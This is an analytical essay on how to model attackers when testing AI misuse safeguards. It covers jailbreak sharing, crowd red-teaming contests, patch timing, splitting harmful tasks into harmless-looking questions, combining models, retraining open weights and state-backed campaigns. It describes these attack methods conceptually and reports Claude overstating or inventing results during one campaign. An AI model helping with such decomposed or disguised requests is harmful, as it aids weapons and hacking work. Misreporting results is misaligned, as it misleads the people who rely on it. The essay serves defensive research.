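A red team would have to work under the conditions Wang and colleagues describe to persuade them that simple attackers are the wrong standard. It would attack a product in use, with an ordinary customer's access, while the company banned accounts and patched weaknesses. If the safeguard passed a fixed test set but this team still broke it quickly and repeatedly, that would show that realistic attackers are adaptive. The GPT-5 Mini result is some evidence for this, but it comes from a laboratory test of prompt injection in which no accounts were banned.

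Evidence that testers need not assume an adaptive attacker would have to come from records of actual misuse. Companies would need to follow people whose first jailbreaks failed and show that nearly all of them gave up or were banned before they got anything useful. They would also have to track jailbreaks that one person develops and others copy.

Even good records of this kind might not persuade Nasr and colleagues, because they are asking whether the defence itself works. In their view, no experiment can prove that it does, and a tester can only try as hard as possible to break it and fail. The evidence they would accept is therefore that a safeguard has survived attackers who know its design, have ample computing power and include skilled people. A developer has good reason to ask for this evidence when choosing which defence to build on. To decide whether to release a model, the developer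 also needs to know how many of the model's users could mount such an attack, which *The Attacker Moves Second* does not try to measure.

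## The case for treating attackers as a group that shares jailbreaks

Most jailbreaks are text, so novices can easily copy one that a skilled person has found. Counting the users who could mount an adaptive attack makes sense if each works alone, but not if they share jailbreaks. On this view, testers should assume an attacker who combines the skill of the best jailbreaker willing to publish with the intentions of the most dangerous person who can read the published jailbreak. These two people need not know each other or want the same thing. The jailbreaker may be a hobbyist who enjoys the puzzle and would be appalled by the other person.

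### The arithmetic of many attackers

Suppose 1,000 people attack a safeguard independently, and each has a 0.1% chance of finding a universal jailbreak. The chance that all of them fail is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. A red team that imitated one typical member of this group would almost certainly report that the safeguard held.

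If people who find a jailbreak don't share it, an average of one person in the group ends up with a working jailbreak. If the first finder always publishes it and everyone else copies it, the average is 632. Even if only one finder in ten publishes, the average is about 96.

Publishing a jailbreak also makes later attacks cheaper. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's summary of the test by Timm and colleagues, estimates that an attacker with its toolkit would need more than $14,000 to find a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, if one exists. Once someone shared that jailbreak, the next user would need only a few minutes and the price of an account. Evaluators who follow the Common Criteria, an international standard for IT security, have scored finding an attack separately from using it, and some newer scales rate how easily others could discover a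 jailbreak.

The 63% figure depends on the attackers trying different things. If all 1,000 work through the same list of known tricks, they succeed or fail together, and the group is hardly more dangerous than one attacker. The 632 figure depends on the jailbreak working for other people's requests, and many jailbreaks don't. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), a study of a large public contest, found that most successful attacks were tailored to one model and one task, although a significant number worked across many models and tasks with little change.

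### Evidence that people reuse jailbreaks

*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) examines 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people shared on Reddit, Discord and elsewhere between December 2022 and December 2023. Of the 803 accounts that contributed, 632 did so only once, while 28 kept refining jailbreaks for more than 100 days. Readers far outnumbered contributors. One Reddit forum devoted to jailbreaking ChatGPT had about 13,500 members, but the prompts collected there came from 183 accounts.

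Five of the prompts succeeded on 95% of forbidden requests to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of the five had been online for more than 240 days. Those models are long out of date, and the requests that worked most often concerned political lobbying, legal opinions and pornography. The study provides good evidence that a few people write jailbreaks for a much larger audience, but little evidence about weapons.

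*Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, May 2026) reports on FAR.AI's test of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The model refused every harmful request that the team made directly. The team then tried a jailbreak written for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and shared on social media. It worked unchanged on every request, across chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks and terrorism, and took about 15 minutes of effort. The jailbroken model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

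Two other attacks in the same test took an attacker about 45 and 150 minutes, and each succeeded 99.6% of the time. Copying a published jailbreak therefore saved the attacker between half an hour and a little over two hours. Many people could jailbreak a model this weak without anyone else's help. Sharing matters most when a jailbreak is hard to find and easy to reuse, and tests that recruit a crowd give the best evidence of how hard jailbreaks are to find.

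### Anthropic's two crowds

Anthropic has twice invited outsiders to attack prototypes of its Constitutional Classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first, a two-month bounty programme on HackerOne, a platform that pays people for finding security flaws. Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants. About 183 took part actively, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). Anthropic gave participants ten harmful questions and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten.

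None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model gave. Under a stricter standard that required similar detail, no participant answered more than six questions, even when all of that participant's reports were combined. This prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, far too much for a product. Another report at first seemed to succeed on every question, but a deployment error had let some text through after a classifier flagged it. Sharma and colleagues reasonably did not count this as a failure of the classifiers, but the answers would have been just as useful to a real attacker.

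Sharma and colleagues combined each person's reports but not the whole crowd's, so the test's headline result is about individuals. At the half-detail standard, four reports answered even the hardest question, so participants who pooled their work would have had answers to all ten. Many of those answers were probably worth less than their scores, because the most successful participants mainly exploited the grading system. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, complained that a jailbreak for only some of the questions would also have exposed a worrying gap. His complaint is stronger if attackers share, because a group can assemble a full set of answers from partial jailbreaks.

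The crowd was also small. If each participant had the 0.1% chance in the earlier example, 183 people would find nothing about 83% of the time. So despite this result, a group of 1,000 attackers could still be likely to succeed.

Anthropic's second group of attackers did succeed, in a demonstration that the company opened to the public for a week in February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post accompanying the paper, reports 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days. Four entrants did in the last two, and one of them, a team, used what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

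One person working full-time would have needed nearly two years to put in 3,700 hours, but anyone who received the winning jailbreak could have used it the same day. Hours alone do not explain why this crowd succeeded and the first did not, because the two also received different feedback. An automatic grader told people in the demonstration whether an answer was detailed enough, while most participants in the bounty programme got feedback once and then a single retry. Anthropic has kept using crowds since. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) credits HackerOne's support for human red-teaming of the successor system.

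### The Arena and current bounties

Gray Swan, a security company, runs an online platform called the Arena where anyone can attack AI models for prizes. *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes the opponent as "essentially the whole world of red-teamers" and contrasts it with fixed tests. Gray Swan reports that the first contest, in autumn 2024, drew 631 participants and about 100,000 attempts on 25 models.

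*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes a much larger contest. In March and April 2025, almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on agents built on 22 models, and more than 62,000 attempts succeeded. The average success rate was 5.7% for direct attacks, in which the user is the attacker, and 27.1% for prompt injection, which matters less for misuse.

The organisers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and replayed them against 19 models, including two that had not been in the contest. The attacks got most models to break their rules on nearly every task within 10 to 100 attempts. Attacks that had worked on the more robust models also tended to work on weaker ones. These results are direct evidence that one person's jailbreak can work for someone else on another model, though they do not show how well a random attack would work, because the organisers chose attacks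 that had already succeeded.

Gray Swan now tests newly released models with attacks from its contests. In November 2026, its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* put the chance that a single attempt would get help with chemical weapons at 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts succeeded independently, someone with twenty such attacks would have about a 25% chance of succeeding at least once on the first model and 69% on the second. The actual chances may be lower, since similar attacks tend to fail together.

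Some companies also keep bounties open for longer. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for the first prompt that got answers to all five of its biology questions without triggering moderation. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned this into an ongoing private programme, added GPT-5.6 and doubled the reward. Participants must apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Gray Swan's prizes have grown too. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, puts the new Arena's prize money at $300,000. But some of the Arena's work has little to do with misuse. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a three-week Gray Swan bounty, co-sponsored by several developers, that covers only prompt injection.

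### How paid participants differ from real attackers

Some test conditions make participants stronger than real attackers. Anthropic points out that a criminal could check a model's answer only by trying to follow it, which takes far longer than asking a grader. The company also left its classifiers unchanged throughout the demonstration, though it could change them in normal service.

Other conditions make participants weaker. Gray Swan's 2025 *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* limited each person to one registration and banned automated tools. Sharma and colleagues chose people partly for their ethical judgement, which is sensible but excludes the people the safeguard is meant to stop. They also paid out once an answer had half as much detail as an unguarded model's, and acknowledge that better incentives might have produced stronger attacks.

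Prizes affect what people look for. Gray Swan awarded much of its 2025 prize money for the number of successful attacks, so participants did well by breaking many models on many tasks. *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*, a profile of the company in Forbes' Bosnian edition, describes a 23-year-old security engineer who began because he found it funny to watch models fail. He entered more than 1,000 challenges in almost a year and earned $10,000. Someone planning an attack would care much more about getting one complete set of correct answers.

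The most relevant rule required Gray Swan's participants to keep successful attacks private until 30 days after the contest ended, and prizes for being first gave them another reason not to share. The contest therefore tested many people working separately. It could show whether any of them could find a jailbreak, but not how far a group could improve it or how much a less skilled person could do with it. Testers could measure the second by giving a winning jailbreak to people with no jailbreaking skill and recording how many of their harmful requests the model answers.

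### The time between publication and a patch

Developers can also read the public forums where attackers share jailbreaks. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) states that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it. If so, an adversary model in which every published jailbreak works forever is too pessimistic. The model should let attackers use a jailbreak only until the developer notices and blocks it.

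How long a jailbreak keeps working can matter a great deal to a novice. Suppose a plan needs sixty answers and the novice can act on three a day, the ceiling in Clymer and colleagues' safety case. The plan then takes twenty days, so if the developer blocks the jailbreak after five, the novice has used only fifteen answers. The novice could ask all sixty questions on the first day and save the answers, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that people could harvest dangerous information this way before a patch arrives. But the novice can't ask in advance about problems that haven't come up yet, such as why a particular step failed, so a quick patch still removes much of the help that novices need most.

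Developers do patch some jailbreaks. In early 2025, researchers at the security company Wallarm got DeepSeek's model to reveal its hidden instructions and told DeepSeek, which fixed the problem. According to Dark Reading's *DeepSeek Jailbreak Reveals Its Entire System Prompt*, Wallarm withheld the details in case the same tricks worked on other models. Shen and colleagues found that after OpenAI updated ChatGPT in November 2023, about 71% of the jailbreaks they tested succeeded less than 10% of the time. But the most effective prompts still worked 48% of the time, and light editing raised that to 86%. A tester who includes patching in the adversary model should therefore also ask how long a patch keeps working once people start adapting the old jailbreak.

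The developer also has to find out that the jailbreak exists. About a third of the prompts that Shen and colleagues collected came from Discord servers, which people can join only with an invitation link. The team found those servers through a public directory, so their count leaves out unlisted groups. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking, which would spread a method among dangerous people without publishing it where the developer might see it. Someone who finds a jailbreak could also sell it on the black market, where buyer and seller both benefit from keeping it secret.

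People who want to warn a developer about a jailbreak often have no good way to do so. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who have both reported jailbreaks, found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offer concrete routes. To report chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks through these routes, people must be accepted into a bounty programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google argues that such problems need long-term work across several disciplines, and it relies on reporting tools inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found no way to describe a jailbreak method in those tools. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that it had produced instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated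 reply.

Non-disclosure agreements prevent some of the copying that makes shared jailbreaks dangerous. They can also stop someone who finds a jailbreak from warning another company whose model is vulnerable to it. Anthropic's newer channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 avoids this problem by not requiring such an agreement. Anyone can submit a report, tell other affected companies and publish at a time agreed with Anthropic, though the company does not pay for reports.

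Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse for jailbreak reports across the whole industry. It would grade each report, warn every affected developer at once and let the finder publish after a limited delay. They base the idea on CERT/CC, an American centre that has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. The clearinghouse would also publish how long fixes take for each model, which testers need to know to include patching in an adversary model.

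Struppek and colleagues attacked DeepSeek-V4-Pro through DeepSeek's own service, where the company could have blocked a jailbreak that had been public since the previous model but had not. Even a quick fix there would not have protected the copies people had already downloaded, because a developer cannot patch open weights after release. Before releasing an open-weight model, a tester has to assume that any jailbreak published later will keep working on downloaded copies for as long as people use them.

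## Attackers with many accounts, other models or open weights

Most of the tests described so far set an attacker against one model at a time, and many count only what the attacker gets in a single conversation. Someone planning real harm can spread harmless-looking questions over many conversations and accounts, give a model without safeguards the requests that a guarded model refuses, or download an open-weight model and retrain it. A safeguard that passes a test of one model in one conversation can still fail against all of these methods.

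### Harmful tasks split into harmless questions

In January 2025, a man set off a bomb in a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel. He had asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) uses the case to argue that tests built on openly harmful requests miss how people misuse models. The case is good evidence that an attacker's questions can look innocent, but weaker evidence of uplift, since a search engine could have answered at least some of his questions.

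The attacker in Brown and colleagues' study runs a weak model without safeguards locally and uses a strong, safeguarded model through its provider. The attacker breaks a harmful task into questions that look harmless, puts them to the strong model separately, and uses the weak model to assemble the answers. The defender has the usual safeguards and can also review everything a user has asked under one account. The researchers call a defence that uses this history "stateful".

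They needed new questions to test this because existing ones were too harmless or too easy. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of the questions in WMDP, a widely used multiple-choice set on hazardous knowledge, so WMDP can't show whether a safeguard stops anyone. On the chemical, biological and cybercrime parts of HarmBench, another common test, most weak models scored above 80% after a simple jailbreak, so a strong model could add little.

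The team had GPT-4.1 write 4,800 candidate questions. They kept a question only if three strong models willing to answer it agreed on the answer, a Claude model refused it, and weak models got it wrong in at least four of five runs. This left fifty biology questions and a separate set on cybersecurity.

In the study, uplift is the share of tasks the attacker completes with the strong model's help minus the share the weak model completes alone. The table gives the percentage of the biology questions the attacker answered correctly when allowed up to twelve calls to the strong model per question.

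| Strong model | Asked directly | Best of four jailbreaks | Split into harmless questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 65.6% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 70.7% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |
| o3-mini | 77.7% | 86.1% | 81.2% |

Splitting questions into harmless-looking pieces made the most difference against GPT-5, the model that resisted jailbreaks best. GPT-5 answered about 1% of the original questions but 48.3% of the pieces. A tester who tried only jailbreaks would have rated it far safer than the other models and missed that splitting was an easier way to get answers.

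The uplift is smaller than the table suggests, because a refusal scores zero while a weak model guessing among four options would get 25% right. GPT-5 adds about 26 percentage points over guessing, not the 49 between its first and last columns. The test also has only fifty questions, its answer key is the consensus of three models, and a real attacker has no list of options to choose from. But a control experiment supports the main finding. On WMDP questions, which strong models answer willingly, splitting gave worse results than asking directly, so the gain on the harder questions came from getting answers that strong models would have refused to give if asked directly.

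Split questions are also harder to detect than jailbreaks. Brown and colleagues report detection as an AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing scores 0.5. A small classifier, Llama-Guard-3-8B, scored 0.71 on jailbreaks and 0.60 on split questions. Training it on examples of the same attacks raised those scores to 0.89 and 0.76.

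The stateful defence keeps up to thirty of each user's most suspicious prompts and has a model judge them together. Using a larger model as the judge raised the AUC on split questions from 0.71 to 0.86. This is a real improvement, but a provider has to find rare misusers among millions of ordinary users. A monitor with an AUC of 0.86 might catch half of all misusers and wrongly flag 5% of everyone else. Among a million users, 100 of them misusers, it would flag 50 misusers and about 50,000 innocent people. It could help human reviewers decide where to look, but a company could hardly ban people based on its flags alone. An attacker who anticipates the monitor can cause even more false alarms.

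### Spreading the questions over accounts

For these results, Brown and colleagues assume that the provider can trace all of an attacker's questions to one account. They discuss attackers who switch accounts but did not test them, so the defender in the study has an advantage that a real provider may lack.

Suppose an attacker's plan needs sixty answers and each answer takes twelve calls to the model. If the attacker uses one account, the provider sees all 720 calls together. Splitting the calls evenly across ten accounts leaves 72 in each, so the monitor has a tenth of the evidence about each apparent user. The split does little to hinder the attacker, because each question makes sense without the others.

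Brown and colleagues reply that extra accounts take money and effort. An attacker may need a separate means of payment for each, banks check their customers' identities, and a cluster of new accounts may look odd. They also point to a cyber-espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in 2025, partly by banning accounts. The attackers had split their intrusions into requests that each looked plausible alone. The case shows that bans can help against split requests. Anthropic did not say how the attackers had divided the work between accounts, however, so the case does not show that monitoring each account separately is enough.

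Testers who model account bans as a delay, as Clymer and colleagues do, should allow for attackers who open accounts in advance. An attacker who starts with ten accounts can switch to one of the other nine after the first ban, without waiting to open a new one. The useful measure is the number of accounts a red team uses up before it completes the task. That number depends on whether the provider can tell that several accounts belong to one person, which a test of the model alone can't reveal.

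### Combining models that are safe alone

The idea of combining a strong model with a weak one predates this study. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) described an attacker who can choose a different model at each step and succeeds by eventually obtaining a harmful result. Many harmful tasks include a difficult but harmless part and an easy but harmful part. The attacker gives the difficult part to a capable model that refuses harmful requests, and the harmful part to a less capable model that doesn't refuse them. The capable model never produces anything harmful, so the attacker doesn't have to jailbreak it.

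In one experiment, models had to write working programs that contained a deliberate security flaw, for 100 programming problems with three possible flaws each. Claude 3 Opus succeeded on none of the 300 tasks because it refused. Llama 2 70B, an open-weight model, complied but lacked the ability, succeeding on at most 3.3%. Together, the two models succeeded on 43%.

That pair gives the most dramatic contrast, but a sensible attacker would have started with a better weak model, such as Mixtral 8x7B, which reached 25% alone. The best combination, Mistral 7B with Claude 3 Opus, reached 50%, so access to the capable model roughly doubled the attacker's success rate. GPT-4 judged the results and another model wrote the problems, so the exact rates are uncertain, but combining models probably did help.

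Brown and colleagues later objected that the 2024 paper used example tasks that newer models did not refuse, and that it did not compare combinations with ordinary jailbreaks. Their own study fixed both problems, using newer models and harder questions, and still found a large effect. In that study, GPT-5 refused almost every harmful question but still helped with half of them. Both papers therefore count against treating perfect refusal as the goal of a misuse safeguard.

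A result for a combination of models can also go out of date even if the safeguard hasn't changed. In the code experiment, stronger open models generally gained more from the same frontier model than weaker ones did. If a rival releases a better open model, an attacker who uses it may need fewer answers from the guarded model. Jones and colleagues therefore want developers to keep red-teaming a model for as long as it is in service, using whatever other models are available at the time.

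### Budgets for altering open weights

An attacker who downloads a model can retrain it, and the developer can't respond by banning an account or updating a classifier. A tester then has to decide how much data, computing power and skill to assume the attacker has.

Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its staff tried to make the model as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the attacker they assumed. This attacker understands machine learning, has strong training infrastructure, can collect specialist data and can spend a seven-figure dollar sum on computing, but can't build a comparable model from scratch. The team had more resources than this attacker, since it used OpenAI's own training system and some of its internal data.

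The retrained model refused almost no requests. In biology, it beat OpenAI's closed model o3 by one point on one of the company's tests and did worse on the rest. It also fell short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. In external tests with the non-profit SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3. The extra training made little difference in hacking, where neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed an attack on any of the simulated networks without hints. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisory group concluded that the model did not reach the High level in either field, even after the extra training.

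This test is demanding, but OpenAI ran it and also wanted to release the model. Wallace and colleagues admit that their data was limited and their tools simple, so another team might have made the model more capable. They retrained gpt-oss but not the rival open models they compared it with, which makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to those rivals than it was. Because this bias works against OpenAI's conclusion that the release added little, it makes that conclusion more credible.

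Researchers trying to build safeguards that survive retraining have assumed attackers with far fewer resources. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues report in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) that retraining could undo earlier methods within several hundred steps, and often far fewer. They instead removed texts on dual-use biology from the data before training models of 6.9 billion parameters, so that the models would have little dangerous knowledge for an attacker to recover. They then attacked the models with up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 305 million tokens (word fragments) of biology text. Each attack took about 17 hours on two H200 chips. The models stayed poor at answering questions about hazardous biology throughout, with no measurable loss of other abilities.

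Running two chips for 17 hours uses 34 chip-hours, which would cost about $100 at an assumed rental price of $3 per chip-hour. That is roughly a ten-thousandth of the smallest seven-figure budget. If the cost rose in proportion to model size, the same attack on a model as large as gpt-oss-120b would still cost less than $2,000. The safeguard is much stronger than its predecessors, but the experiment does not show whether it would stop the attacker OpenAI had in mind.

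Filtering also has a weakness that does not depend on money. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models could use it. Adding Circuit Breakers, one of the twelve defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*, helped against this, but no defence they tried held up when the attacker both supplied the passage and retrained the model. They point out that someone who can already find the right passage gains little from having a model read it. That is fair for looking up facts, but less so for a beginner who has the passage and can't apply it.

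The amount of training data a developer removes seems to matter. OpenAI filtered hazardous material from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several of its biology collections, yet the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, whose biology data had not been cut in the same way. *Deep Ignorance* filtered much more aggressively, and its strongest filter removed more than 8% of all documents.

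In several 2026 tests, attackers needed little time or effort to get past safeguards. FAR.AI jailbroke DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 15 minutes without changing its weights. In July, the AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that safeguards had barely interfered with its tests of that model and of GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. DeepSeek's model sometimes refused, so the testers asked again. The Decoder reported that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 helped with offensive hacking without objection in a joint test by AISI and CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards.

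| | gpt-oss-120b (2025) | Filtered 6.9-billion-parameter models (2025) | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Public, internal and purpose-built sets in biology and hacking | 305 million tokens of biology text | None |
| Retraining | Extensive, on OpenAI's own system | Up to 10,000 steps | None |
| Computing | Seven-figure dollar budget assumed | About 34 chip-hours per attack | Only the cost of running the model |
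| Skill | Expert in machine learning, with specialist data | Able to run a standard retraining job | Able to repeat a refused request |
| Result | Almost no refusals; biology close to o3, little gain in hacking | Hazardous knowledge stayed low unless the attacker also supplied the text | Safeguards barely impeded the cyber tests |

### How far open models lag

Safeguards on closed models would be pointless if people could use open models for harmful work this cheaply and open models could do everything that closed models can. Several groups have measured how far open models lag behind closed ones.

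| Ability measured | Date of estimate | Lag behind the best closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | October 2025 | About 3 months |
| Overall | May 2026 | 4 months on average since January |
| Cyber | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Cyber | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The July figure is from AISI, and the other three are from *Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI. In May, Epoch AI also put the overall gap at 8 points on its capability index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. CAISI's assessment implies a lag of six months, because it judged GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, to be about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, released in December 2025.

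AISI had measured a cyber lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so by its own tests the gap has narrowed. Epoch's later, slightly longer estimate does not show that the gap has widened again, because it comes from different tests and a newer model. AISI adds that it made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it may have overstated their lag a little.

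A safeguard on a closed model therefore limits access to a new capability for a matter of months, and does very little once open models have the same capability. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 each. A closed model's refusals do not prevent such attacks by someone who can pay that and run GLM-5.3, but they can still stop that person from using the closed model for attacks beyond GLM-5.3's ability.

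A delay of a few months helps if defenders use it. AISI describes it as time in which people with access to the best closed models can prepare before others get similar abilities without safeguards. OpenAI placed Astra at its Critical level for cyberattacks in September 2026. If a lag of six to seven months held, an open model of similar ability would arrive around March or April 2027. It may take longer, as AISI warns that its results do not predict whether open models will match the unusually large jump in hacking ability that it saw in April in two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

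Closed models can also help an attacker who has an equally good open one. Brown and colleagues give the example of someone whose computer produces one token a second, while the provider's hardware runs the same model a hundred times faster. An attacker with money can rent faster hardware, so the speed advantage matters most for people with small budgets. The provider may also connect its model to search tools or private data that the attacker can't copy.

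The estimates in the table cover overall ability and hacking, and AISI cautions against applying its figures to other fields. The only evidence for biology is indirect. OpenAI first treated a product as High in biology in July 2025, with ChatGPT Agent, five months before GPT-5.2. If biological skill has kept pace with overall ability, open models at the level of GPT-5.2 have probably passed that point, and a closed model's safeguards now deny novices only the help that open models can't give. How far a developer may cite help available elsewhere in its own favour is a separate question. Wallace and colleagues caution against relying on that argument alone, because a series of open releases could produce the "risk creep" that the Frontier Model Forum describes.

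## Whether safeguards should withstand state-backed attackers

A government that wants an AI model for espionage or weapons research has more options than a lone criminal. It can build a model, steal one, or download an open-weight model that is a few months behind the best closed ones. But state-backed teams still use commercial products, so developers have to decide whether their misuse safeguards should withstand attacks by these teams.

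People who think safeguards should withstand state-backed attackers point first to the harm such attackers could do. A state already has the laboratories, trained staff and protected sites that a novice lacks, so advice from a model is more likely to lead to a working weapon. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers. Most of them thought they were doing basic or defensive work, so a safeguard that screens for harmful intent would not have detected any in most of their questions.

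State-backed teams also have the resources to keep trying. Anthropic describes an AI company that sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique to extract the model's hidden reasoning, and then built a larger operation on the techniques that worked. An intelligence service could similarly spend months on one jailbreak, and it would have good reason to keep the result secret.

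Opponents of including states in the adversary model reply that stopping them achieves little. A state with its own virologists and hackers needs a model's help less than a beginner does, and it can turn to another model if one refuses. Filters strict enough to delay a state may also block legitimate users. Anthropic's first classifier prototype, for example, refused 44% of ordinary traffic. It is also not obvious that a company should bear this responsibility alone, since even nuclear plants are allowed to leave defense against enemy states to the government.

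Both arguments turn on how much a state gains from a commercial model that it could not get elsewhere.

### The GTG-1002 campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

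The group connected Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to ordinary open-source hacking software. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps, such as moving from scouting to attack and deciding which data to take. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings.

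The safeguards failed because the operators misled Claude about who they were and what the work was for. At the attack's peak, the group sent thousands of requests, at several operations per second. Claude's refusals had not stopped the attack, but it went on long enough for monitoring to detect it. Anthropic spent the next ten days mapping the campaign, banning accounts as it found them, warning affected organisations and working with the authorities.

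Outsiders have little evidence with which to check these claims. Anthropic named no victims and published no evidence for its attribution to China. It also left out technical indicators, such as network addresses that other companies could look for in their own records. It did publish these for several later cases. It based the 80 to 90% estimate on the speed, volume and pattern of requests, but did not explain what it counted as a unit of work.

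The degree of autonomy is open to dispute too. Anthropic calls the attack largely autonomous, but it also found that Claude often overstated its results and sometimes invented them, for instance by claiming to have passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its claims. Security companies still gave different accounts a year later. In October 2026, the Russian company F6 said it had not yet seen a fully autonomous AI attack in real conditions, according to CNews' *Гибридный заход* (2026). In November, Google said it had for the first time found attackers using AI to discover and exploit flaws without human involvement, according to Khaama Press' *Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026).

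The most important gap for the debate about states is that Anthropic does not estimate what the group would have achieved with its own hackers or with another model. Since the tools were ordinary, a capable state team could probably have carried out any one of the intrusions by hand. Claude may have mainly supplied labour, which let a few people work on many targets at once.

### Other state-linked users

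In February 2024, OpenAI, working with Microsoft, cut off five groups linked to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia, and it has published regular threat reports since then. CPO Magazine's *OpenAI*, a summary of the October 2025 report, describes state-linked users who mostly wanted to do existing work faster and with fewer mistakes. One China-linked account drafted phishing messages aimed at Taiwanese chip companies and American universities. Its user also asked ChatGPT how to move the work to DeepSeek, which supports the argument that a blocked state will go elsewhere.

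Some of this use involves influence campaigns rather than hacking. Digital Watch's *AI misuse exposed as OpenAI details global disinformation and scam networks* reports that OpenAI linked some accounts to Chinese law enforcement, and that their activities included planning influence campaigns. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that a Chinese influence operator used more than one AI model.

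Anthropic's 2026 cases involve more ambitious uses of AI. In one, a Russian espionage group, which Anthropic associates with the hackers known as Midnight Blizzard, targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The group's AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, rebuilt the malware until the products no longer detected it. This goes beyond saving labour, because defenders rely on the time attackers lose replacing detected tools. In July 2026, Microsoft provided some independent support for the case by publishing its own account of one of the group's methods, attacking people through hotel Wi-Fi.

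In another case, a researcher linked to the Chinese military's Academy of Military Sciences used Claude to build software for jamming radar and choosing air-defence targets. The researcher changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. The researcher was also running a separate, private model on an internal network, but still used Claude.

These people risked showing their plans to an American company by using Claude. That suggests they valued it more than the alternatives, though some may have found it convenient or underestimated the monitoring. More careful groups may never appear in these reports. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* points out that Anthropic sees only misuse of its own models, and that skilled attackers may choose open models to avoid being watched. F6 counted nine state-aligned groups that used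 AI tools against Russian companies in 2026, up from isolated cases the year before. F6 also found traces of an open-source attack platform on a server belonging to one of these groups. If the group ran that platform on an open-weight model, no developer could have banned the group.

### What stronger safeguards have achieved

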